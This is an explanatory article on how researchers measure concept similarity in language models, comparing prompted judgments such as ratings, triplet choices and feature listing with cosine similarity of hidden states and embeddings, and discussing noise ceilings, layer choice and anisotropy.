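# Similarity in language models: elicited judgments compared with internal representations

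## What are the two ways of measuring similarity in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are built on language models. Words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, so a model that gets good at prediction also learns a lot about which words, and which things, are alike. Researchers measure this in two ways. They estimate *elicited similarity* from what the model outputs when someone asks it to rate, choose, list features or associate, for example by telling it to rate the similarity of a cat and a rat from 1 to 7. They calculate *representation-based similarity* from the lists of numbers into which the model converts the two words. The two measures can disagree even when both come from the same model.

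For a long time researchers could use only the second procedure, comparing internal representations. Latent semantic analysis, a technique from the 1990s, represents each word as a list of numbers derived from the contexts in which the word appears, and it cannot answer written questions. To give it a synonym test, researchers calculated which answer word was nearest to the target word and counted that as the model's choice. Current models can answer test questions directly, so Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the same tasks as human participants.

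Collecting similarity judgments is the older method outside computing. Psychologists cannot directly observe how a person represents colours, so for decades they have asked people how similar pairs of colours are and worked out an arrangement that would produce those judgments. For colours, the result is the familiar colour wheel. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the same method on language models, partly because companies keep the internals of many leading models private, so outsiders can study only the models' behaviour.

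### Tokens, layers and cosine similarity

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the tokens around it (in GPT-style models, only those before it). The model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. The vector the model computes for a token at a given layer, while processing a particular text, is called a *hidden state*, or activation.

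A model has no single vector for "cat", because the word's hidden state is different at every layer and in every sentence. A researcher therefore has to pick a layer and decide whether to embed the word alone or in a text. Long or rare words also break into several tokens, so the researcher has to choose how to get one vector from them. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) uses the vector of the last token, while *SimLex-999 for Dutch* (Brans and Bloem, 2024) averages the vectors of all the word's tokens.

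Once each word has a vector, the usual measure of likeness is *cosine similarity*: the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, three invented vectors of two numbers each could represent the words "cat" (3, 2), "rat" (3, 0) and "meow" (0, 2). The first number could mean "is an animal" and the second "has to do with cats", though a real hidden state has hundreds or thousands of numbers, which seldom have such clear meanings. For "cat" and "rat", the dot product is 3 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 9. The lengths are √13, or about 3.61, and 3, so the cosine is 9 / (3.61 × 3) = 0.83. For "cat" and "meow", the dot product is 4 and the lengths are 3.61 and 2, so the cosine is 0.55. By this measure,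 "rat" is closer to "cat" than "meow" is.

Cosine depends only on the vectors' directions. Doubling the rat vector to (6, 0) leaves its cosine with cat at 0.83, but rat is now farther from cat in straight-line distance (3.61) than meow is (3). The "choice" therefore depends partly on the formula the researcher applies to the vectors.

### Four kinds of vector

Papers often write of a model's "representation" or its "embeddings" without further detail, and the words can cover four different things.

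A *static word vector* is a single vector that represents a word in every context, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money have the same vector. Word2vec, FastText and latent semantic analysis all produce static vectors. In newer models, Brans and Bloem treat layer 0, which context has not yet affected, as the equivalent of a static vector.

Hidden states are vectors inside the same model that the researcher questions. Only by using them can a study compare elicited and representation-based similarity within one model, so any gap between the two must come from the procedures rather than from a difference between models.

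A *text-embedding model* is a separate model that turns a whole text into one vector, typically for use in search. Companies often sell one beside their chat model. Researchers who cannot access a closed chat model's hidden states may use a text-embedding model's vectors instead. A study that compares the chat model's ratings with the cosines of those vectors changes both the model and the measure of similarity. The two models may differ in size, training text and purpose, and any of these differences could cause a gap between the ratings and the cosines.

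A *behavioural embedding* runs in the opposite direction. The researcher starts from many choices and fits a set of vectors that would reproduce them. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, did this for people who saw three objects and picked the odd one out, which amounts to picking the most similar pair. Each object i receives a vector xᵢ of non-negative numbers, and the probability that someone pairs i with j when k is the third object is

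P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

A program adjusts the vectors until the observed choices are as probable as possible, while a penalty pushes most of the numbers towards zero. The same approach works on a model's answers. Suresh and colleagues gave GPT-3 triplets drawn from 30 tools and reptiles, then used a different fitting formula to place the 30 words in a three-dimensional space. The space correctly predicted 78% of the answers that they had held back from the fitting. Such an embedding consists of vectors, like the other three kinds, but distances within it count as elicited similarity because it is derived only from behaviour.

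Suresh and colleagues make comparisons both within one model and between models. Within GPT-3, they compare the model's answers with vectors from its own hidden units. They also compare those answers with static vectors from word2vec and with vectors from CLIP, a model that learned to connect images with descriptions.

### The human yardsticks

Neither measure can be checked against a correct answer, so researchers compare both with human similarity judgments. The two common formats for these judgments are ratings of pairs of items and choices among three items.

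The standard English set for pair ratings is SimLex-999, which Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built because earlier sets confused similarity with relatedness. *Similarity* is likeness in kind, as between car and bike, while *relatedness*, or association, links things that go together, such as car and petrol. The instructions for WordSim-353, an older and widely used set, blurred the two, and its raters scored coffee and cup higher than car and train. Hill and colleagues told their raters that related things are not necessarily similar. They gave cup and mug as an example of synonyms, alligator and crocodile as near-synonyms, and car and tyre as merely related. Five hundred people then rated pairs on a scale from 0 to 6, with about 50 people rating each pair.

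The choice of pairs makes the test even harder. Hill and colleagues drew 900 of the 999 pairs from a database of free associations, in which people wrote down the first word that came to mind when given a cue. Nearly every pair is therefore associated to some degree, and a model that captures only association cannot tell the similar pairs from the rest.

Ratings are hard to compare across people because one person's 4 may be another's 5. A *triplet task* avoids the scale by asking participants either which of two items is closer to a third or which of three is the odd one out. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) describe the largest collection of this kind in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. They gathered 4.70 million odd-one-out judgments from 12,340 people about the 1,854 nameable objects in the THINGS database. Covering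 every possible triplet would have taken 1.06 billion judgments, so similarity has to be estimated with a fitted embedding, which here has 66 dimensions.

The third object in a triplet supplies a context for comparing the other two. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a tomato and some milk, which belong together as food when the third object is a table, but when it is wine, the milk may go with the wine instead. Averaging over many third objects gives a similarity that depends little on any one of them. The participants in THINGS saw photographs without captions, so a language model that receives only the names of the objects is answering a somewhat different question, which may explain some of its disagreement with people.

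### Scoring a measure against people

Suppose that 20 people are asked whether rat or meow is closer in meaning to cat, and 15 pick meow. A model given the same question in writing also answers "meow", but its vectors, the invented ones above, put rat closer to cat. The prompted answer scores 1 because it matches the majority, and the vectors score 0. Linhardt and colleagues call the share of matches over many triplets choice accuracy. The triplet comes from their study, in which most people chose meow and the vectors of every pretrained model put rat closer to cat. The prompted answer is hypothetical.

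A researcher could also score each measure against the 20 people one by one. "Meow" then matches 75% of them and "rat" 25%. No fixed answer can do better than 75%, because the people disagree among themselves. This limit on agreement is called the *noise ceiling*. On triplets that at least 20 people had judged, Zheng and colleagues found a ceiling of 67.3%. The 66-dimensional THINGS embedding predicts about 64% of individual choices, which is close to the ceiling of about 68%, while guessing would give 33%.

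The noise ceiling depends on whose judgments are compared. When Hebart and colleagues repeated triplets to the same person after a short interval, the ceiling rose to 86%, which means that much of the apparent noise consists of stable differences between people. On SimLex-999, two raters correlate at 0.67 on average, and Hill and colleagues use this figure as the ceiling for models. But models are compared with the average of all the raters, which is less noisy than any one rater's judgments. On WordSim-353, a single rater correlates at 0.61 with another rater and at 0.76 with the average of the others. A model that scores above 0.67 on SimLex-999 has therefore not necessarily outperformed a person. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, address this problem by giving the ceiling as a range. The upper bound compares each person with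 the average of everyone, and the lower bound excludes that person from the average.

Triplets use a few comparisons at a time, while *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, uses all the pairs of items together. The researcher records how similar the items in each pair are according to one source, does the same for a second source, and correlates the two tables. Nili and colleagues mention sources as different as brain activity, people's judgments and the hidden layer of a neural network. *Representational geometry* explains that researchers don't have to work out which unit in one system corresponds to which unit in the other, because RSA compares only the similarities. Nili and colleagues advise correlating ranks instead of raw values, because a cosine of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much similarity as one of 0.4.

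For the invented vectors, with invented human ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, the tables look like this:

| Pair | Cosine | Rank | Human rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, rat | 0.83 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| cat, meow | 0.55 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| rat, meow | 0.00 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 0.5. The vectors score zero on the triplet but do tolerably well here, because rat and meow are the least similar pair in both the vectors and the human ratings. Three pairs are far too few for a real analysis; the 30 concepts used by Suresh and colleagues give 435 pairs.

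*Procrustes R²* compares the points themselves. It applies when both sources place the same items in a space, as a behavioural embedding and a set of hidden states do. The procedure shifts the two sets of points to a common centre, scales them to the same size and rotates one to bring matching points as close together as possible. R² is then the share of the variance in one set that the other accounts for. The rotation is necessary because the axes of a fitted space are often arbitrary. For example, rotating the three invented vectors by 90 degrees gives cat (−2, 3), rat (0, 3) and meow (−2, 0). The distances between them stay the same, so R² between the original and rotated sets is 1. Suresh and colleagues report a squared Procrustes correlation, which they liken to the r² of ordinary statistics. A high value needs careful interpretation when the items fall into two far-apart groups, such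 as tools and reptiles, because much of it can come simply from both spaces separating the groups.

The instructions given to human raters can also reverse which measure counts as right. Under the SimLex-999 rules, cat and meow would be related but not similar, like car and tyre. Raters would presumably rate cat and meow as less similar than cat and rat, so the vectors would be right and the prompted answer wrong. The wording used for the cat, rat and meow triplet, "closer in meaning", lets people judge by either similarity or relatedness.

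This leaves three questions. Across many items and models, which measure agrees more with people? Why would a single model answer meow when its vectors favour rat? When the two measures disagree, which is better evidence of what the model represents? Agreement with people cannot settle the last question by itself, because a model may organise its concepts in a way that no person does.

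## How are similarity judgments elicited, and do different questions give the same answer?

A researcher can ask a language model how similar a hammer and an axe are by requesting a numerical rating, a choice between two words, a list of properties, or the words it associates with each. Each kind of question requires a different method for turning the answers into a table of similarities. If the tables disagree, the model has no single elicited similarity to compare with its vectors, and the result of any comparison depends on which question the researcher asked.

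### Pair ratings

The most direct method is to ask a model to rate the similarity of two concepts on a scale. Suresh and colleagues told GPT-3 to answer with one number from 1 ("extremely dissimilar") to 7 ("extremely similar") and then asked how similar the two concepts were. Each prompt covered one pair, although a prompt can also include several.

The study's 435 pairs share only seven possible whole-number ratings, so many pairs tie, and a tie doesn't show which pair is more alike. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), a test of basic world knowledge, has the same problem with plausibility ratings from 1 to 5. A model gets half a point if it rates a plausible and an implausible combination the same.

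The model's probabilities contain finer information than the number it prints. Before producing a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that for hammer and axe it puts 0.3 on "5", 0.5 on "6" and 0.2 on "7". The most probable answer is 6, but the probability-weighted mean is

0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.9.

For another pair the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The printed answer would again be 6, but the mean would be 6.3, so the two pairs would no longer tie. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) calculates both numbers for models' ratings of words on qualities such as arousal.

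Probabilities from a real model need adjusting first, because the same digit can exist as two tokens, one with a space in front and one without. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which applies the method to a questionnaire, adds up the probabilities of these variants and rescales the totals to sum to one. Adding the variants can change which answer is most probable. If one answer has two variants at 0.25 each and another has a single variant at 0.40, the first has the higher total, but a model that always prints its most probable token will print the second. Scales that go beyond 9 need a further correction, because a "1" may be the beginning of a "12".

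The model may also be likely to answer with something other than a number. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) therefore adds up the probability of all valid ratings and discards any answer where the total is below 0.20. This removed 23 to 40 of the 1,260 ratings in each run of its first study. Pretrained models without instruction tuning needed more help, so their prompts included four example ratings from an unrelated survey.

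Weighting has little effect when a model puts almost all of its probability on one answer, which *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) describes as spurious certainty. To counter this, the paper raises the *temperature*, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads over the possible tokens, to 10. The order of the answers stays the same, but the less probable ones count for more. The mean then depends on the temperature as well as on the model. The same model can also give different results under different scoring rules, as the title of *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) indicates. For its rating method, that paper tried scales built on four words ("likely", "appropriate", "plausible" and "possible") and reported the best-performing one for each model.

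### Triplet choices and ordinal embedding

Suresh and colleagues used triplet questions, which give a target and two options and ask for the option more similar in meaning to the target. They put these questions to GPT-3 and to two openly available Google models, FLAN-T5 XXL and FLAN-UL2. When the target was a shovel and the options were an alligator and a spanner, two versions of GPT-3 chose the spanner and both FLAN models chose the alligator. When the options for a shovel were a caiman and a crocodile, FLAN-UL2 replied "Dangerous" instead of naming either animal. A weakness of the format is that it requires a choice even when, as in that triplet, neither option is much like the target.

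A single choice gives only an order: the target is closer to this word than to that one. *Ordinal embedding* combines thousands of such orders into a behavioural embedding. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, set out the usual model. Every concept is a point in space, and the probability that a respondent finds target i closer to j than to k is

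P = f(Dᵢₖ − Dᵢⱼ),

where D is the squared distance between two points. The function f rises with the difference and equals ½ when the two distances are the same. A common choice for f is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

For example, suppose the current arrangement puts "cobra" at a squared distance of 1 from "snake" and "gecko" at a squared distance of 3. The difference of 2 implies a probability of 0.88 that the respondent chooses "cobra". If the respondent chose "cobra", the points can stay roughly where they are. If the respondent chose "gecko", the program moves "gecko" towards "snake" and "cobra" away from it. The program makes many such small adjustments over the whole set of answers.

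This model is based on distances, while the formula that Zheng and colleagues used for odd-one-out choices is based on dot products of non-negative vectors. The difference hardly matters in practice. When Studdiford and colleagues fitted both models to the same human judgments about 77 concepts, the resulting spaces matched with a Procrustes R² of 0.99.

Ordinal embedding also needs relatively few judgments. For n concepts in d dimensions, the number grows roughly as n × d × log₂ n, which comes to about 440 of the 12,180 possible questions for 30 concepts in three dimensions. Suresh and colleagues collected 3,600 judgments from 18 American participants, who answered 200 each, and gave GPT-3 the same 3,600 triplets. They used 90% of the answers for fitting. The human space correctly predicted 75% of the remaining human answers, close to the GPT-3 space's 78% on the remaining GPT-3 answers.

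### Feature listing and verification

Researchers ask about similarity explicitly when they use ratings or triplets. In feature listing, they instead ask respondents what each thing is like, then work out similarity from the overlap between the listed features.

The human data came from feature lists made at KU Leuven in Belgium. 1,003 Dutch-speaking students each received six to ten words and wrote down about ten features for each. The lists covered 295 animals and artefacts. Four raters then judged whether each feature was true of each concept. Suresh and colleagues took 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians from this collection, and counted a feature as true if at least one rater had accepted it.

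The researchers imitated both stages with GPT-3. They first asked it five times to list the features of each concept, at a temperature of 0.7, which let the answers vary by chance. They then split the answers into simple statements, so that "has a long neck" became "has neck" and "has long neck". The 30 concepts yielded 580 different features in total. In the second stage, they asked GPT-3 a yes/no question about each of the 17,400 combinations of concept and feature, such as whether alligators are ectothermic. They used a temperature of 0, at which the model always gives its most probable answer.

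The second stage matters because no list is complete. GPT-3's features for an alligator included a tail, tough skin and the ability to stay underwater. Those for a caiman, a close relative, included a short body, the ability to swim and being a reptile. These samples share no features, although nearly all the features are true of both animals. Before verification, the table of concepts and features contained 786 ones and 16,614 zeros. Afterwards it had 7,845 ones, about 260 per concept. The similarities therefore come mostly from yes/no answers about features that GPT-3 had not listed for the concept. The yes/no stage can also catch mistakes in the lists, such as the wings GPT-3 gave to an anvil, but a model that answers yes too readily would make all the concepts look more alike.

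Each concept is now a row of ones and zeros. The cosine similarity of two rows is the number of features they share divided by the square root of the product of their feature totals. If an alligator had 250 features and a caiman 240, with 230 in common, their cosine would be 230 / √(250 × 240) = 0.94. To make these similarities comparable with the triplet results, Suresh and colleagues used multidimensional scaling, which places items in a small number of dimensions while preserving the distances between them as closely as possible. They again used three dimensions.

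### Free association

Free association leaves the answer almost entirely open. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight instruction-tuned models one noun at a time as a cue and asked for five single words in the order they came to mind. They repeated this 126 times for each of 5,000 nouns, with different random seeds, and counted how often each response followed each cue. Two cues count as similar if they draw similar responses, even when neither ever appears as a response to the other.

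Raw counts would give too much weight to words that are common responses to almost any cue. *Positive pointwise mutual information* corrects for this by dividing a word's share of the responses to one cue by its share of all responses, taking the natural logarithm of that ratio and replacing negative values with zero. Suppose that "leash" and "animal" each make up 10% of the responses to "dog". If "leash" accounts for 0.1% of all responses, its ratio is 100 and its weight is 4.6. If "animal" accounts for 5%, its ratio is 2 and its weight is 0.7. The similarity of two cues is the cosine between their rows of weights.

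The drawback is sparse data. The models gave more than 600 usable responses per cue, but on average these included only about 22 different words. Most pairs of cues share few or none of those words, so their measured similarity is close to zero even when the cues are slightly alike.

Schiekiera and colleagues also ran a forced-choice task on the same nouns. The model saw a cue and 16 candidates and picked the two that were "most similar or closely related". Over 313 trials per cue, every other noun appeared once as a candidate. This task fills the table much more evenly than free association and is a better guide to the models' activations. Depending on the model, only 62% to 97% of answers were valid on the first attempt, so the researchers had to repeat many questions. The wording also covers both likeness and association. In the prompt's example, the right answers for "dog" are "cat",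 which is like a dog, and "leash", which goes with one, so the task does not measure quite the same thing as a rating on a similarity scale.

### Thirty tools and reptiles

The procedures differ so much that we would expect some disagreement between them, even in people's answers. To see whether a model's answers disagree more than people's do, Suresh and colleagues used three of the procedures on the same 30 concepts, with both people and GPT-3. The human feature lists were in Dutch and dated from the early 2000s. American online workers judged the triplets in 2022 and the pairs in 2023, when ten people rated all 435 pairs.

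The human results agreed well. Measured by Procrustes R², the spaces from features and triplets shared 96% of their variance, those from features and pair ratings 84%, and those from triplets and pair ratings 72%. Features and triplets agreed most even though they were collected in different languages, on different continents and about two decades apart, while triplets and pair ratings agreed least even though Americans did both tasks in English within about a year. For these concepts, the kind of question affected people's answers more than language or culture did.

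GPT-3's results depended heavily on the task. The table gives the percentage of variance in each human space that each GPT-3 space explained.

| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human triplets | Human pair ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified features | 89 | 78 | 89 |
| Triplets | 82 | 80 | 69 |
| Pair ratings | 32 | 14 | 51 |

Verified features did best, and pair ratings did worst by a wide margin. GPT-3's verified features matched human pair ratings better than its own pair ratings did, so asking GPT-3 and people the same question did not guarantee agreement. FLAN-T5 XXL did even worse on pair ratings, which failed to separate the animals from the tools.

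The verified features matched the human spaces better than the unverified feature lists, the vectors from GPT-3's hidden units, or the vectors from word2vec and CLIP. So in this study, one form of elicited similarity was closer to human similarity than representation-based similarity from the same model was. Whether that holds more widely depends on the question asked, because elicited similarity would have looked poor if it had been measured with GPT-3's pair ratings.

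GPT-3's verified-feature space explained 72% of the variance in its triplet space and 66% of the variance in its hidden-unit space. Its pair-rating space explained less than half of the variance in either the verified-feature space or the triplet space. Suresh and colleagues concluded from this that conceptual structure is consistent across tasks in people but not in language models.

### Do language models lack a stable core of concepts?

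To explain the difference, Suresh and colleagues point to some theories of human memory, which hold that a single core of conceptual knowledge, largely unaffected by context, guides behaviour in many tasks. They suggest that GPT-3 may differ because its word vectors vary with context. A change of prompt could therefore reorganise the concepts themselves, and the model "may not have a coherent conceptual 'core' driving its behaviors". This explanation is plausible, but the data support it less firmly than the paper's title suggests.

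Most of GPT-3's inconsistency comes from the pair ratings. Without them, its verified features and triplets share 72%. People's triplets and pair ratings also share 72%, which the paper treats as a sign of robust concepts. A fairer comparison uses people's features and triplets, which share 96%. That gap is real, but much less dramatic than a failure to cohere. The paper's conclusion also states that the triplet space did not align well with human feature norms, but its results show 82% agreement.

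The pair ratings may have failed because GPT-3 used the number scale badly. The human ratings were averaged over ten raters, which smooths out differences between raters and allows values between whole numbers. Suresh and colleagues do not describe averaging GPT-3's ratings, either over repeated answers or over token probabilities. They report high reliability for the human ratings (0.98) and features (0.81) but give no equivalent figure for GPT-3. Without one, it is unclear how much of the disagreement between GPT-3's results on different tasks reflects a change in its concepts and how much is noise in its answers.

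The choice of concepts creates a different problem, because the division between tools and reptiles can inflate Procrustes R². If this division accounted for 90% of the variance in each of two spaces, the Procrustes correlation would be about 0.9, and R² about 0.81, even if the arrangements within each group were unrelated across the two spaces. That R² is as high as several of the figures in the table. In the human data, the triplets and pair ratings separated the two groups strongly and showed comparatively little structure within them.

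Counting the possible triplets leads to the same conclusion. With 15 concepts in each group, 52% of triplets have one option from the target's own group and one from the other. Another 26% have two options from the other group, such as a caiman and a tortoise for an anvil. Only 22% require a distinction within a group, such as whether a cobra is closer to a gecko or a toad. Two respondents who knew only which words were tools, and guessed when that didn't decide the answer, would agree on about 76% of triplets. The prediction rates of 75% for people and 78% for GPT-3 therefore cannot show that either space captures anything finer than the two groups.

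This weakness makes GPT-3's good results less impressive, and it may hide differences within the groups, where Suresh and colleagues noticed that the structure from GPT-3's triplets looked very different from the human one. It also makes the poor result more surprising. Any ratings that clearly separated tools from reptiles should have scored well, yet GPT-3's ratings explained only 14% of the variance in the human triplet space. Something went badly wrong in that task, either in GPT-3's concepts or in its use of the rating scale.

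Agreement with people was lower for more varied concepts, which suggests how much the two groups raised GPT-3's score. Studdiford and colleagues used 128 objects ranging from animals to furniture, and the best of their 77 models reached an R² of 0.49 with people, compared with 0.80 for GPT-3's triplets. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the newer study used 30 dimensions and its human participants saw photographs.

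As a remedy, Suresh and colleagues had some of the models write out their reasoning before answering. This brought the results closer to people's, but agreement between tasks improved for only some models and never approached the human level. That supports their conclusion, since careless answering alone would be easier to fix.

Dependence on context may not rule out a core, because similarity is a relation between concepts, and relations can stay the same when every vector changes. If a new prompt shifted all 30 vectors by the same amount in the same direction, every vector would change but the distances between them would not. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that the relations between concepts converge across contexts on a structure that does not depend on the context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with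 Shared Geometry* (2026) likewise reports consistent relations among representations that individually change with context, and proposes this as a way for concepts to be both stable and flexible.

Both of these works study internal representations, so neither shows that a model's answers would agree across tasks. But they allow another reading of the GPT-3 results, in which the relations between concepts may be fairly stable but some questions elicit them poorly. The 2023 data are consistent with both this reading and the absence of a core, because answers would vary with the question in either case.

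### Have newer models changed the result?

GPT-3 is several generations old, and results of this kind can change quickly from one generation to the next. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a task closely tied to similarity, using mammals, birds and vehicles from the same Leuven collection. People who learn that cats have some property more readily conclude that lions have it than that giraffes do, because lions are more like cats. Han and colleagues tested 11 such patterns. GPT-3.5 failed to reproduce many aspects of human behaviour. GPT-4, released only months later, matched it well except on one pattern, in which adding evidence weakens an argument.

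No published study appears to have repeated the three-task comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026. The 2023 finding is still the accepted view, and *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites it as a fundamental difference between people and language models. A convincing repeat would need concepts from many categories, several runs of each question to measure noise, and ratings that use the token probabilities.

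Recent work covers only parts of this question. Studdiford and colleagues included current models but used only triplets. Schiekiera and colleagues gave eight models two tasks, forced choice and free association, but mainly compared each task's results with the models' activations. Forced choice matched the activations better, so the two tasks cannot have produced identical similarities, though this does not show how much they differ.

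*The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested feature listing on abstract concepts, which Suresh and colleagues left out, by having 21 models generate properties and sorting these into types. The three models it examines most closely produced more verbal associations than people did and fewer properties about emotions and inner states. Across concepts, the best of the 21 models correlated with people at only about 0.37, against an estimated ceiling of about 0.97. The study did not include the kind of yes/no verification that helped GPT-3, so the result may partly reflect what models mention rather than what they would accept as true. The models also agreed with one another much more than with people, which random noise in the answers would not produce.

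## How is similarity read from embeddings and activations?

A researcher who measures similarity with cosines has to choose which vectors to compare. This makes the method less objective than it looks, even though, unlike asking a model, it needs no rating scale or instructions that the model could misinterpret. Schiekiera and colleagues took vectors for their 5,000 nouns from all eight models, at every layer except layer 0 and in four different contexts. The models have 286 such layers in total, so the study produced 1,144 tables of similarities, any of which could be presented as "the model's representation" of those nouns.

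### Layer, token and context

Researchers have often used the last layer by default. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested this choice on ten models, using data on nearly 10,000 words and 58 of their features, such as how pleasant people find a word, how concrete it is and how often it occurs. At each layer they fitted a *linear probe*, a formula that predicts a feature from a weighted sum of the numbers in the word's vector. From each probe's score, they subtracted the score that the same procedure reached on shuffled data. By this measure, the last layer was not the best for any feature in any model. In the five GPT-style models, fewer than 1% of the best results came from the last fifth of the layers.

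This is probably because the last layers prepare the model's prediction. After "cat", a GPT-style model has to predict a word such as "sat", and a vector that is useful for this need not resemble the vectors for other animals. No earlier layer is best for everything. Word frequency was easiest to recover from early layers, and pleasantness and concreteness from later ones. The best layer may also differ between a probe and cosine similarity, because a probe can ignore the parts of a vector that don't help it, while cosine similarity uses the whole vector.

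For a word of several tokens, the order in which the model processes them also matters. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) gives the example of "picnic", which splits into "pic" and "nic". A GPT-style model computes the vector for "pic" before it processes "nic", so that vector would be the same if the word were just "pic". The vector for "nic" draws on both tokens. Averaging the two vectors, as Schiekiera and colleagues do, therefore combines one that reflects the whole word with one that reflects only its first half.

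Reading order affects whole sentences in the same way. In "The bat flew out of the cave", a GPT-style model computes the vector for "bat" before it reaches "flew", so nothing yet shows whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. In "Deep in the cave we saw a bat", "cave" comes before "bat", so the vector can reflect the animal meaning. Models such as BERT, which read in both directions, don't have this problem.

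Tikhomirova and Wulff compared three contexts: the word alone, the word inside the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and an average over 50 sentences from the web. Adding surrounding text improved the recovery of all 58 features. The 50 sentences did somewhat better than the question, but the question came close with a fraction of the computation. But in the study by Schiekiera and colleagues, the 50-sentence average matched the models' own judgments least well, perhaps because it blends a word's different senses.

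### Prompts for text-embedding models

Context also matters for text-embedding models, although their users often give them bare words. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, tried eight input formats on seven of these models. One was the bare word, three added spaces before or after it, and four put a short phrase in front, such as "meaning: cat". He correlated the cosines with human ratings on three benchmarks: SimLex-999, WordSim-353 and MEN-3000, which has relatedness ratings for 3,000 pairs. The table gives Spearman correlations on SimLex-999 for the bare word and two of the phrases.

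| Model | Bare word | "meaning: [word]" | "Represent the semantic concept: [word]" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Voyage AI voyage-3 | −0.07 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

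The prompt "meaning:" improved results for all seven models here, raising 19 of the 21 scores across the three benchmarks. Voyage-3's cosines for the bare words were almost unrelated to human ratings, but a prompt turned them into a respectable measure. The gains were smaller where the bare words already worked well. With its best prompt, text-embedding-3-large rose from 0.72 to 0.81 on WordSim-353 and from 0.78 to 0.86 on MEN-3000. Because Spearman's correlation depends only on order, a prompt that raised every cosine by the same amount could not have produced these gains.

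Ranjan's headline figures are somewhat optimistic because he chose each model's best prompt on the same benchmark he reported. The best prompt on one benchmark can lower scores on another. "Represent the semantic concept" gave Cohere's model the top SimLex-999 score in the study but lowered its WordSim-353 score from 0.72 to 0.65. Even adding one space before each word cut the WordSim-353 score of text-embedding-3-large from 0.72 to 0.55.

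Ranjan suggests that these models learned mostly from sentences, so a lone word is an unusual input, and that the prompt steers them towards the word's meaning. His experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and the companies don't publish how they trained their models. Because the prompt changes only the input and not the model's weights, a poor score on bare words is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

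### Vectors in a narrow cone

Even with well-chosen vectors, the size of a cosine can mislead. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case from a Mamba language model, which keeps a running summary of its input instead of looking back at every token. For ten sentences on unrelated subjects, including cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, the running summaries had an average cosine of 0.9999 with one another. When the researchers instead represented each sentence by averaging the model's outputs across tokens, the average cosine was 0.453.

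Vectors are *anisotropic* when they crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly in all directions. According to the history in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Mu and Viswanath described a dominant shared direction in static word vectors in 2018, and Ethayarajh found anisotropy in the hidden states of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 in 2019. It persists in newer models. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured it in 21 models from five families, using translated sentences in ten languages. At the layers they examined most closely, random pairs of hidden states had an average cosine between 0.86 and 0.99, depending on the model. A cosine of 0.9 between "cat" and "rat" could therefore be no higher than the cosine between two unrelated words.

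Much of the crowding can come from an offset that all the vectors share. For example, the invented vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a dot product of 99 and each has a length of √101, so their cosine is 99/101 ≈ 0.98. The cosine is high because the first component, which they share, is much larger than the second, on which they differ. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), is called *mean-centring*. It leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

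Centring makes each similarity depend on the other words in the set. For example, if two words have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), their mean is (10, 0), and the centred vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a cosine of −1. Adding a third word with the vector (10, 6) moves the mean to (10, 2). The first two centred vectors become (0, −1) and (0, −3), and their cosine changes to 1. Studies average over far more words, so adding one changes little. But the same two words can still have different centred cosines in a study of 30 tools and reptiles and a study of 5,000 nouns, because the means differ.

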